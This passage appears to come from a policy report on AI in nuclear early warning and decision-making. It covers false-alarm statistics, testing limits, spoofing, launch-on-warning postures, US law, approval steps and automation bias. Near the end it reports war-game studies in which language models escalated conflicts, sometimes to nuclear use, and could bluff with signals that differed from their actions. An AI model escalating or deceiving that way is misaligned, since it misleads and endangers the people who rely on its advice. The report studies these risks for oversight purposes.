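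AI could also combine, or fuse, signals that mean little separately. Suppose a faint heat signal and a faint radar echo are each 20 times as likely when there is a missile as when there is not. If the two are independent, seeing both is 400 times as likely with a missile as without. NORAD's Pathfinder tool already fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner report that the data used to be in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it together.

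But separate systems also exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, when officers compared NORAD's processed display with data that came directly from the sensors. If a single fused picture replaced both, officers would have nothing to compare it with. Podvig points out that calling headquarters might not help either if nobody there knows how the software produced the picture. After 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the two sources under most conditions before sending crews to their planes. A government that adopts AI fusion should keep that comparison and give officers the raw data alongside the software's conclusion.

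Training the software is harder than designing it. The attacks in its training data would be simulated, while most examples of harmless activity, such as space launches, sunlight and fires, would be real recordings. The software might then learn to tell simulated data from real data instead of attacks from harmless activity. Software that did so would get excellent test scores but be useless in a war. In the 1979 alarm, a simulated attack appeared on the live display, and a classifier trained on simulated attacks might well have labeled it real with full confidence.

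Testing cannot fully solve this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but it would test only conditions that have already occurred. The Soviet satellites were new in 1983 and failed in an alignment of sun, cloud and orbit that their designers had not expected. War would bring many more unfamiliar conditions, including jamming, damaged sensors and large numbers of conventional missiles.

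An enemy, or a third country that wanted two rivals to fight, could also feed the software false signals (spoofing). Faking the heat of hundreds of missiles would be difficult, so altering the data on its way to the command post would probably be easier. Spoofing could also hide an attack. A rival might cause harmless false alarms for weeks, until operators made the software less sensitive, and then launch. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers of 1980 could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. But officers prepared for this trick may treat an obvious malfunction as the first sign of war.

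### Why alarms are more convincing in a crisis

How much leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, then a million days will bring about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms will be real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be one in 1,000, and about 91 per cent of alarms would then be real.

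| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is right, with false alarms on 1 day in 10,000 | Alarm is right, with false alarms on 1 day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

An alarm that is probably true in the crisis would almost certainly be false if the same equipment raised it in peacetime. Cutting false alarms tenfold helps in both cases, but ten out of eleven peacetime alarms would still be false.

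Leaders have to guess the chance of an attack, and fear may make them guess too high. If they believe it is one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100,000, they will think an alarm from the first system is 91 per cent likely to be real, when the true figure is 9 per cent. A crisis may also cause more false alarms, as rivals move forces, test missiles and jam each other's sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, only half of all alarms would be real, even if the chance of attack really were one in 1,000.

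Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a similar argument about the errors of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thinks they could have been far more dangerous during a serious confrontation or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. The good outcomes of those years are therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis. The 1983 case is better evidence because it came during a period of high tension, but it involved only one officer's recorded judgement.

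People who fear an attack can also explain away evidence that should expose an error. Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected an American attack to be massive, but the Russian officers of 1995 had a theory of why an attack might involve even a single missile. As nuclear states plan for smaller, regional attacks, a small number of missiles becomes a less reliable sign of a false alarm.

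Independent sensors are the best protection, because their value does not depend on anyone's guess about the rival's intentions. A cloud that fools a heat-sensing satellite, for example, should not fool a radar. Suppose two rather poor sensors each detect 99.5 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 100. If the system warns only when both agree, and their errors are independent, it detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000.

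A fault that affects both sensors removes most of that benefit. If faulty software makes both appear to report an attack on one day in 1,000, false alarms become 11 times as common, and an alarm during the crisis is correct 47 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent. The faulty chip in 1980 had a similar effect, because it corrupted the message that NORAD sent after analysing data from all the sensors. Using AI to combine sensor data adds another place where such a fault could occur.

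When false alarms are very rare, automation bias can also grow, because an officer might serve a whole career without seeing one. Officers in 1980 rejected false signals every day. Exercises in which the correct response is to reject a convincing alarm could replace some of that experience.

### Whether faster detection buys time

Some warnings leave almost no time to decide. In October 1979 a US radar mistook a rocket body falling from orbit for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. Earlier detection would seem an obvious improvement.

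Speeding up the first step, detection, would save little time, though. If a satellite alert already reaches a command centre within four minutes, as the Pentagon believes it does in China, instant detection would save four minutes at most. Checking the alert faster would save more. In the half-hour sequence for an intercontinental missile, the leader's briefing begins at about minute 10, and the leader has to decide by about minute 20. Software that finished the checks by minute 5 could give the leader 15 minutes instead of 10.

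An earlier briefing gives the leader more time to decide only if procedures reserve the extra minutes for that purpose. If the leader must decide within ten minutes of the start of the briefing, starting it earlier only makes the decision earlier. Staff might also use the extra minutes to present more options, or planners might count on them to launch more missiles before the first impact.

Faster warnings can also rest on less evidence. Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning, and satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. But radars could not confirm the satellites' reports during the first 15 minutes, so a Soviet leader would have had more time to think but no new evidence until the radars either detected the missiles or did not. AI that identifies a launch from a few seconds of data has the same weakness. Its earlier warning helps if the leader uses the extra minutes to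 wait for the second sensor.

In 1980 officers lost far more time at the end of the process. Three minutes after the first false reading, NORAD reported that there was no attack, but the alert lasted another 30 minutes. Podvig thinks it might have helped if the checklists had let officers record that they did not trust the display and could not explain its behaviour. AI could also help by looking for corrupted messages, impossible numbers or natural explanations for a signal. A tool that only gives officers reasons to doubt a warning cannot start a false alarm, although an enemy might try to use it to hide a real attack.

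Faster detection can even shorten the time to decide for a state that previously had no early warning, because it makes launch on warning possible and so gives the leader a deadline. AI may also speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing their forces before they have decided what to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that this fear will make launch on warning more attractive, and notes that people under time pressure rely more on snap judgements.

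A government that wants faster detection to give its leader more time to decide could set the decision deadline by the expected moment of impact, regardless of when the briefing starts. It could also forbid officers from requesting a launch decision until two independent kinds of sensor agree. It could easily test both rules in exercises by measuring how many of the saved minutes the person playing the leader receives.

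### Who can launch on warning

The United States keeps its land-based missiles ready to launch promptly, so a president could order a launch on warning but does not have to. Kadlec (2026), in Pentagon testimony to Congress in April, called these missiles the "most responsive leg" of US nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March that there would be no new formal review of nuclear policy. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review." The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites a report that Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, meaning the ability to reduce an enemy's attack by striking its forces on a massive scale. That might weaken one reason to launch quickly,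 since hitting an enemy's silos is useful only while they still hold missiles, but it would not by itself take any American missile off alert.

Russia's practice is less clear. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, attributes a two-sensor check to Russia, which suggests that it could launch before the warheads arrive. Podvig describes Russia's standard procedure as waiting for explosions, which suggests that it would normally not launch that early. Both accounts can be correct if Russia keeps the ability to launch early without planning to depend on it. Its missiles on high alert would allow either response.

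China appears to be acquiring the option to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The US Department of Defense calls this "early warning counterstrike" in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), and expects China to refine and practise it for the rest of the decade. In December 2024 China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a response would require. The department also thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. Korda has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the department may have other intelligence.

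Gebara (2026), in testimony to a House subcommittee, argued that China's new launch-on-warning posture and wider variety of weapons would give its leaders new options for nuclear coercion. Launch on warning is a weak tool for coercion by itself because it is a response to an attack. But leaders who are confident they can launch their silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them might take more risks in a conventional conflict.

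### Whether to keep the option

The main argument for launch on warning is that an attacker may find the silos empty. Kadlec says land-based missiles set an "impossibly high bar" for a comprehensive attack on US nuclear forces. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* adds that these missiles are constantly ready and have direct communication with the country's leaders, which could matter a great deal in the first minutes of a war. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many ground-based sensors and command posts, so the whole system may work only before impact.

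Supporters also think critics exaggerate the danger of a mistake. A commentary on the defence website Warrior Maven points out that no US false alarm had led to a missile attack conference by the time Hart and Goldwater reported. This is a fair reply to claims that the United States nearly launched in 1980. But it is much weaker evidence that the risk is low in a crisis, when commanders would already be tense and more likely to believe an alarm.

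Opponents reply that a country with submarines at sea loses rather little by waiting. Each US land-based missile carries one warhead and there are 450 silos, so a successful attack on all of them would destroy at most about a quarter of the country's deployed warheads. A launch in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and nobody can recall a launched missile. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that US safeguards had already weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became part of the war plans. Until then, leaders were supposed to have confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

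An invented example shows how the survivability of the other forces affects how certain a warning must be before launching is the better choice. On the scale where complete destruction is −100, suppose that launching on a false alarm is 95 points worse than waiting, and that waiting in a real attack is 5 points worse than launching because most of the country's weapons are on submarines and will survive. Launching is then better only if the alarm is more than 95 per cent likely to be real. If the country has few survivable weapons and waiting in a real attack is 60 points worse, the threshold falls to 61 per cent.

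More accurate warning can make a mistaken launch more likely under this policy. In the crisis example, the government with submarines would wait if it thought an alarm was 91 per cent reliable, but would launch if better software raised that to 99 per cent. If its leaders had overestimated the chance of attack a hundredfold, the alarm they thought was 99 per cent reliable would be only about 50 per cent reliable. The example leaves out the attacks that launch on warning might deter. That effect is probably small for a state with secure submarines, because the submarines already deter the same attack.

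The best alternative is therefore to have forces that can survive an attack, but building them takes years and a lot of money. A government that already has them can adopt a delayed response, launching only after nuclear explosions confirm the attack. The means to confirm an attack exist. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a US military instruction that covers both missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. But leaders and communications must also survive, which requires airborne or mobile command posts and a clear line of succession.

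A country that waits to launch can still start its bombers' engines and send up command planes, since neither step commits it to a nuclear attack. Hart and Goldwater thought the bomber alerts of 1980 were prudent for this reason. But a rival may see such steps and raise its own alert. When journalists asked the Pentagon at the time whether a false alarm could set off such a chain reaction, an official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

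Lowering the alert level of missiles, for example by storing their warheads separately, goes further by making it physically impossible to launch them for hours or days. The usual objection is that both sides might race to restore their missiles to readiness in a crisis, and that the first to finish could be tempted to strike. That danger is much smaller if each side has enough submarines at sea, because neither then needs its land-based missiles to retaliate. The United States could therefore lower the alert level of its silo missiles while weakening deterrence only a little, provided its submarines stay hidden and in contact with its leaders.

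China has a harder choice than the United States. Fewer of its weapons would survive a first strike, so it would lose more by giving up launch on warning. On the invented scale, its leaders would be closer to the 61 per cent threshold than to the 95 per cent one. Quieter submarines and routine dispersal would do more than faster satellites to let them wait.

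## Deciding which nuclear tasks AI may perform

A government could use AI for many nuclear tasks, from inspecting bombers for worn parts to warning of missile attacks and proposing targets. A single rule for all of them would either forbid harmless uses or permit dangerous ones, so a government has to decide task by task.

### What nuclear-armed states already use

The broadest public survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (SIPRI, 2026), which draws on official documents, technical journals and the trade press. Much of this material is about what a weapon may contain, so the table separates reports of actual use or development from guesses. Saalman does not cover Russia, so the Russian entries come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and earlier accounts of the Poseidon torpedo.

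| State | What public reports describe | What analysts infer or think possible |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Models that help scientists maintain warheads; drones that scan B-52 bombers for maintenance crews | AI in bomber communications and in the president's conference calls |
| China | Satellites that identify small objects; research on predicting the paths of hypersonic weapons | AI guidance in the DF-26 missile; decision aids in bombers; faster sorting of warning data |
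| India | AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles; an AI image processor for Rafale jets | AI in the control systems of nuclear vessels |
| Russia | Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo | Uncrewed nuclear bombers |

Some of these links to nuclear weapons are loose. Saalman includes an AI-piloted drone that flew in formation with a nuclear-capable F-15E, but the flight does not show that the drone has a nuclear role. Performance figures can also mislead. China's Jilin-1 satellite reportedly identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision, which normally means that 95 of every 100 labels it assigns are correct. That figure does not measure how many objects it misses, which matters more when trying to find every missile launcher.

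US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has been fairly open about how it intends to use AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a conference in October 2024 that AI would improve decisions but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most adoption was still to come. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that American NC3 has more than 200 components and that some of them, including early-warning sensors, already use simpler forms of AI.

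India has disclosed much less. Its defence ministry's 2022 overview of military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman found that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject.

Governments have the least reason to hide their use of AI in maintenance, production and image analysis, so the public evidence is best for those tasks. The lack of public evidence about AI in warning and advice is only weak evidence that nobody uses it there.

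### US policy and law

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing," the promise covers warning and advice as well as launch. But it requires only that a person take part, and that person might do little more than pass on the software's output. Cotton repeated the promise in 2025, and Saalman notes that the Trump administration has not explicitly overturned it. Because it is only policy, a president can change it without Congress.

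For conventional weapons, the Pentagon uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the directive that contains it, objects to the word "loop" because it wrongly implies that a person supervises a weapon all the way to impact. His objection is reasonable for a missile that steers itself after launch. However, some aircraft carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, and it is unclear which standard applies to software used for both missions.

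Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the act for fiscal year 2025 declares that AI must not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This principle applies after the president has decided, so it would not prevent software from misleading the president beforehand.

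The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards. The act also creates the AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials, to develop the Pentagon's AI policy.

The bill for 2027 could go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Both chambers released new texts on 8 December, but *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) indicates that they had not settled everything.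 A ban would become law only if both chambers passed the same text containing it and the bill was then enacted.

Even the Senate committee's version would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill in June to forbid that. Such a simply worded ban would treat very different activities alike. Planners have months to check a target list that software drafts in peacetime, but there may be no time to check the software's choices when it picks out moving launchers during a war.

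Legal limits now matter more because companies have less freedom to set their own. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

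### Six steps before approval

A law can forbid the worst uses, but officials still have to judge the rest. They could take each proposed use through six steps:

1. **Define the task.** "Helping with missile warning" is too vague to test. "Estimating whether a heat signal comes from a rocket, and showing the estimate to the watch officer" is specific enough.
2. **Trace the output.** Officials need to know who or what receives it, and what happens next. A maintenance forecast might feed into a readiness report that a leader reads in a crisis.
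3. **Ask whether someone can catch and reverse an error.** This includes asking how long that would take and what evidence the person would have.
4. **Test the software with its users.** The conditions should be as close as possible to those of real use.
5. **Set limits.** These should cover what data the software can see, what it can change, when staff may use it and how they will work without it.
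6. **Review the approval.** Officials should do this at fixed intervals and after any important change to the software, its users or its purpose.

The third step separates the tasks most clearly.

| Task | Who or what receives the output | Chance to catch and reverse an error | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Technicians | Good: they can inspect the part | Approve, with random inspections |
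| Network defence | Security staff, or the network itself | Good on office networks, poor on launch-order lines | Approve, but let it only advise on launch-order lines |
| Sensor classification | Watch officers | Fair if they have other sensors and a few minutes | Approve as one source of evidence among several |
| Option drafting | Planners, or the leader | Good in peacetime, poor in a ten-minute briefing | Approve for planning; restrict in a crisis |
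| Launch authorisation | Weapon crews or launch equipment | None after launch | Refuse |

Maintenance is the easiest nuclear task to approve for AI, though it carries some risk. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a poorly secured model of an ageing warhead could leak technical secrets. Software could also miss the same defect throughout the force, leaving a large part of it unusable rather than a single missile. Random inspections protect against this. If 5 per cent of missiles have a defect that the software overlooks, inspecting 60 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective missile.

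Whether AI should handle **network defence** depends on what the software is allowed to do. If it wrongly disconnects an office computer, someone loses an afternoon's work, but disconnecting a line that carries launch orders could block those orders, just as an attack would. A government could therefore let the same software act alone on the office network but only raise an alarm on the network that carries launch orders.

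**Sensor classification** is harder to judge because an error can reach the leader within minutes. The safeguards already described for missile warning, such as access to raw data and a second kind of sensor, should apply here too, and the software should not be able to raise the alert level.

If software is used for **option drafting**, a leader may notice a bad option on its list but is unlikely to notice that a better one is missing. In peacetime, planners can spend weeks comparing the software's list with their own. During an attack warning, when there isn't time for that, the software could be limited to finding plans that people had already reviewed. Experiments in which language models escalated simulated conflicts are another reason for caution.

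**Launch authorisation** fails at the third step, and no test could make up for that. The main argument for automating it is that a country could still retaliate if its leaders were killed, but there are other ways to ensure this.

The procedure could make officials too cautious if they compare software only with perfection, since tired or badly trained people also make mistakes. The right comparison is with how the task is done now. A classifier that sometimes fails may still deserve approval if officers make fewer serious errors with it than without it.

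### What testing can show

Testing works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. Suppose that software raises a false alarm on any given day with probability *p*, independently of other days. The chance of *n* days without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Engineers set this equal to 0.05 to find the highest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence. The answer is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

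| Test period without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 1 day in 30 |
| 10 years | 1 day in about 1,200 |
| 82 years (30,000 days) | 1 day in 10,000 |

This is where the 82 years for missile warning comes from. A single false alarm during the test would lengthen the test to about 130 years. Good software could also easily fail. If its true false-alarm rate were exactly one day in 10,000, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of going 30,000 days without a false alarm. Software with a tenth of that rate would have a 74 per cent chance.

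Updates make it harder to gather evidence that a model is reliable. A new version may behave differently, so strictly speaking, testing has to start again. If a supplier updates its model every three months, no version gathers more than about three months of evidence. A nuclear force might therefore do better to keep an older model that it knows well.

Engineers could save time by testing two sensors separately if they knew that the sensors' errors were independent. About 300 days of testing could show that each sensor raises a false alarm on no more than one day in 100. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong together on no more than one day in 10,000. But the separate tests would not show that the errors are independent. To rule out a shared fault that occurs on one day in 10,000, the engineers would still need the full 30,000 days.

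Engineers have too few recordings of real quiet days to test the software for false alarms, but they could test it for missed attacks in an afternoon by using simulations. If it detects all of 300 simulated attacks, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of attacks like those. However, a real attack may look different from the simulations.

Tests are still valuable because they can reveal bad software quickly. A classifier that raises a false alarm about once a month will probably do so within a few months of testing. But if even one failure in 10,000 days would be unacceptable, safety has to come mainly from limiting the harm a failure can cause.

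### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

One such limit is to have a person check the software's output, but this can add very little protection if the person has come to trust the software. Suppose the software raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If an officer judges the evidence independently and rejects 90 per cent of these alarms, a false alarm gets past the officer on only one day in 100,000. If the officer trusts the software and rejects only 30 per cent, one gets past on about one day in 14,000.

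Experiments suggest that such trust is dangerous. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz quotes their main result, which is that people without the aid did better on a monitoring task. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

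In missile warning, an error could mean overlooking a real attack or believing a false one. Watch officers have much more at stake than people in laboratory experiments, so they might take more care. But they also spend long periods monitoring equipment that is nearly always right.

Trained crews have made similar errors in war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Horowitz blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the crews also had very little time and not much other information. Nuclear warning officers could face the same pressures.

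To study who is most likely to trust AI too much, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overconfidence in AI was most common among those who knew a little about it, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to officers. If it does, a short introductory course could make officers trust AI too much, and they would need longer training that shows them how it fails.

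Officers did doubt their machines in the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, but better software would give their successors fewer reasons for doubt.

Lack of time can also make human control a formality. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) asks what control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they need AI to keep up. A person who has 30 seconds and sees only the software's conclusion can refuse to act on it, but has no good basis for doing so.

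A government can measure how well officers reject false alarms, which it cannot do for the rarest software failures. If officers reject all 30 convincing false alarms in a series of exercises, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their failure rate at about 10 per cent. The exercises should also include real attacks, or officers could pass by rejecting everything. The exercises should be unannounced, since people are more suspicious when they expect a test.

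### Horowitz's three stages of trust

Horowitz thinks that trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. At first people expect too much of it, which encourages automation bias. After some disappointments they trust it less than they should, even though it is improving, which he calls the trust gap. Eventually they learn from experience what to expect of it, which he calls calibration.

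The trust gap can also do harm. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well, which probably hurt their army's performance. A nuclear force that rejects good software might similarly take longer than necessary to recognise a false alarm. But Horowitz adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

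This model helps explain mistakes in both directions, but it does not predict when people will move from one stage to the next. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype and that people differ in what they know, so two officers on the same shift could be at different stages. Calibration also requires feedback, and nuclear officers get very little on the cases that matter most. They can learn how software handles sunlight and space launches, but not how it handles a nuclear attack. If each new model behaves differently from the last, they may never have time to become calibrated.

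### Does a secure second strike make states more careful?

Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer risks with AI. His argument is based on incentives, so it needs checking against what states do. He cites senior American officials' lack of enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear tasks, and expects vulnerable states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

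In the war game on hacking nuclear command networks, many vulnerable teams automated retaliation or delegated launch authority, as Horowitz would predict. This offers some support for Horowitz's view, but the players were not real leaders and did not have to build an actual system.

Evidence from real states is less clear. Russia has thousands of warheads and missile submarines at sea, yet it has developed Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. That may be true, but it is a different explanation from doubt about its second strike. Russia might also fear that missile defences will one day stop its retaliation. Outsiders cannot directly observe how confident Russia is in its second strike. If they infer from Poseidon that Russia feels insecure, they cannot then use Poseidon as evidence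 that insecure states take risks.

China and India have smaller arsenals and more reason to worry, so the theory predicts that they would be more tempted than the United States to automate critical nuclear decisions. The public record neither confirms nor refutes this. Both countries reportedly use AI in or near their nuclear forces, but no public evidence shows that either has automated such a decision. The United States has the most documented uses, partly because it publishes the most, and those uses are mainly in low-risk work such as maintenance.

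Type of government is another possible explanation. Horowitz points out that autocrats may want automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, but with only nine nuclear-armed states, it is hard to separate this motive from fear of a first strike.

A better test would follow one state as its confidence changed. Saalman describes a small example, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The report warned that AI and better sensors could threaten US missile submarines, and it suggested exploring mobile land-based missiles rather than faster or more automated launch procedures. One report is limited evidence, but it shows that a state that feels less secure can respond by making its forces harder to destroy.

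Horowitz's claim is therefore plausible but largely untested. A secure state will not necessarily be careful, since it can still adopt AI to save money or to keep up with a rival. The claim is more useful as a warning to a government that feels vulnerable, because it will be under the most pressure to approve risky uses just when an error would be most dangerous.

### Who should check

The Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) propose different checks. The Federation proposes a standard risk assessment for each AI system the United States considers adding to its nuclear forces. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information, using data like the data it would handle in service. They would also watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how the software and the operators respond.

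Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and three Pentagon bodies would write the assessment. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. They know the systems well, but Strategic Command would set the rules, apply them and use the product. An office under pressure to modernise may judge its own plans leniently. The proposal also sets no passing score.

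NTI recommends that every nuclear-armed state conduct fail-safe reviews and include AI in them. These are independent, periodic examinations of a country's nuclear and related systems, intended to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. Because the reviews cover the whole enterprise, they could reveal dangers that separate approvals miss. For example, if a force uses ten AI tools and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of seriously misleading someone, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10 per cent a year. If several tools use the same underlying model, they may all fail at once.

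A periodic review held every five years would miss many generations of software. It would also need people who understand both AI and nuclear operations, but NTI warns that AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. Secrecy makes it harder to bring the two groups together.

A government could use both, with a risk assessment before each approval and an independent review of how all the approved tools work together. The reviewers would need the power to suspend a tool, and they would need a record of failures and near misses between reviews. The Senate committee's bill would create such a record for military AI and autonomous weapons. Liang reports that the bill would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has asked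 Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

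## Using language models for advice and war games

A language model, which learns to write and answer questions from large amounts of text, can influence a nuclear decision without being connected to a launch system. An adviser might use one to condense a night's intelligence reports into a page, estimate how a rival would react to a strike, and list what the leader could do next. The leader would still be free to choose, but would be choosing from that list with that estimate in mind.

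Leaders received advice from computers long before language models existed. More than 40 years ago, the Soviet Union had a computer program for judging the danger of an American attack.

### The Soviet VRYAN program

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed the program in the 1970s and named it VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review the US government has since partly declassified, gives the fullest account. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger, so VRYAN compared the two countries' military, economic and political power. It used about 40,000 weighted data points, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War.

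The analysts fixed American power at 100. They thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received a monthly report. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

That number was less reliable than it looked. An error of 11 per cent would be enough to turn 45 into 40. The factors that decide a long war of tanks and factories also may not be the ones that tempt a country to start a nuclear war. Random errors in 40,000 figures would mostly cancel out, but an error in the weight given to a whole category would not. The Board suspected that VRYAN appealed to Soviet leaders partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

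The KGB also collected evidence selectively. According to the National Security Archive (2018), its head, Yuri Andropov, told officers in 1981 that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack, although he had no evidence that NATO intended one. A February 1983 directive gave KGB stations abroad 20 tasks, such as monitoring blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. Many of the things they were told to watch would have been very poor signs of an attack, though others, such as activity at missile depots, could have been good ones.

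Selective reporting is dangerous even when every reported sign is real evidence. Suppose officers watch for 20 independent signs, each with a 30 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 60 per cent chance in the month before an attack. On average, they would see six in an ordinary month and 12 before an attack. If they see eight, a government that had estimated a 1 per cent chance of attack should lower its estimate to about 0.3 per cent. But if the officers report only the eight signs they found, and headquarters ignores the 12 they did not find, the estimate rises to about 72 per cent. An adviser who asks a language model to find signs of an attack in a pile of reports could make the same mistake in seconds.

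In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The KGB had warned its stations that an exercise might be used to hide a real attack. During Able Archer, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, but the National Security Archive reports no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

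The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could not tell how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence that Soviet leaders had made plans based on the program's scores. More plausibly, two years of searching only for signs of an attack made Able Archer harder to dismiss.

American analysts made the opposite mistake without a computer. Two 1984 intelligence estimates confidently stated that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The Board thought the evidence did not justify that certainty and that the president had received too reassuring a picture. Language models can therefore improve on current practice without being perfect, but they have to avoid both kinds of error.

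### Payne's nuclear crisis game

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early experiments from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China war game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

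In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer game with three later models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only a description.

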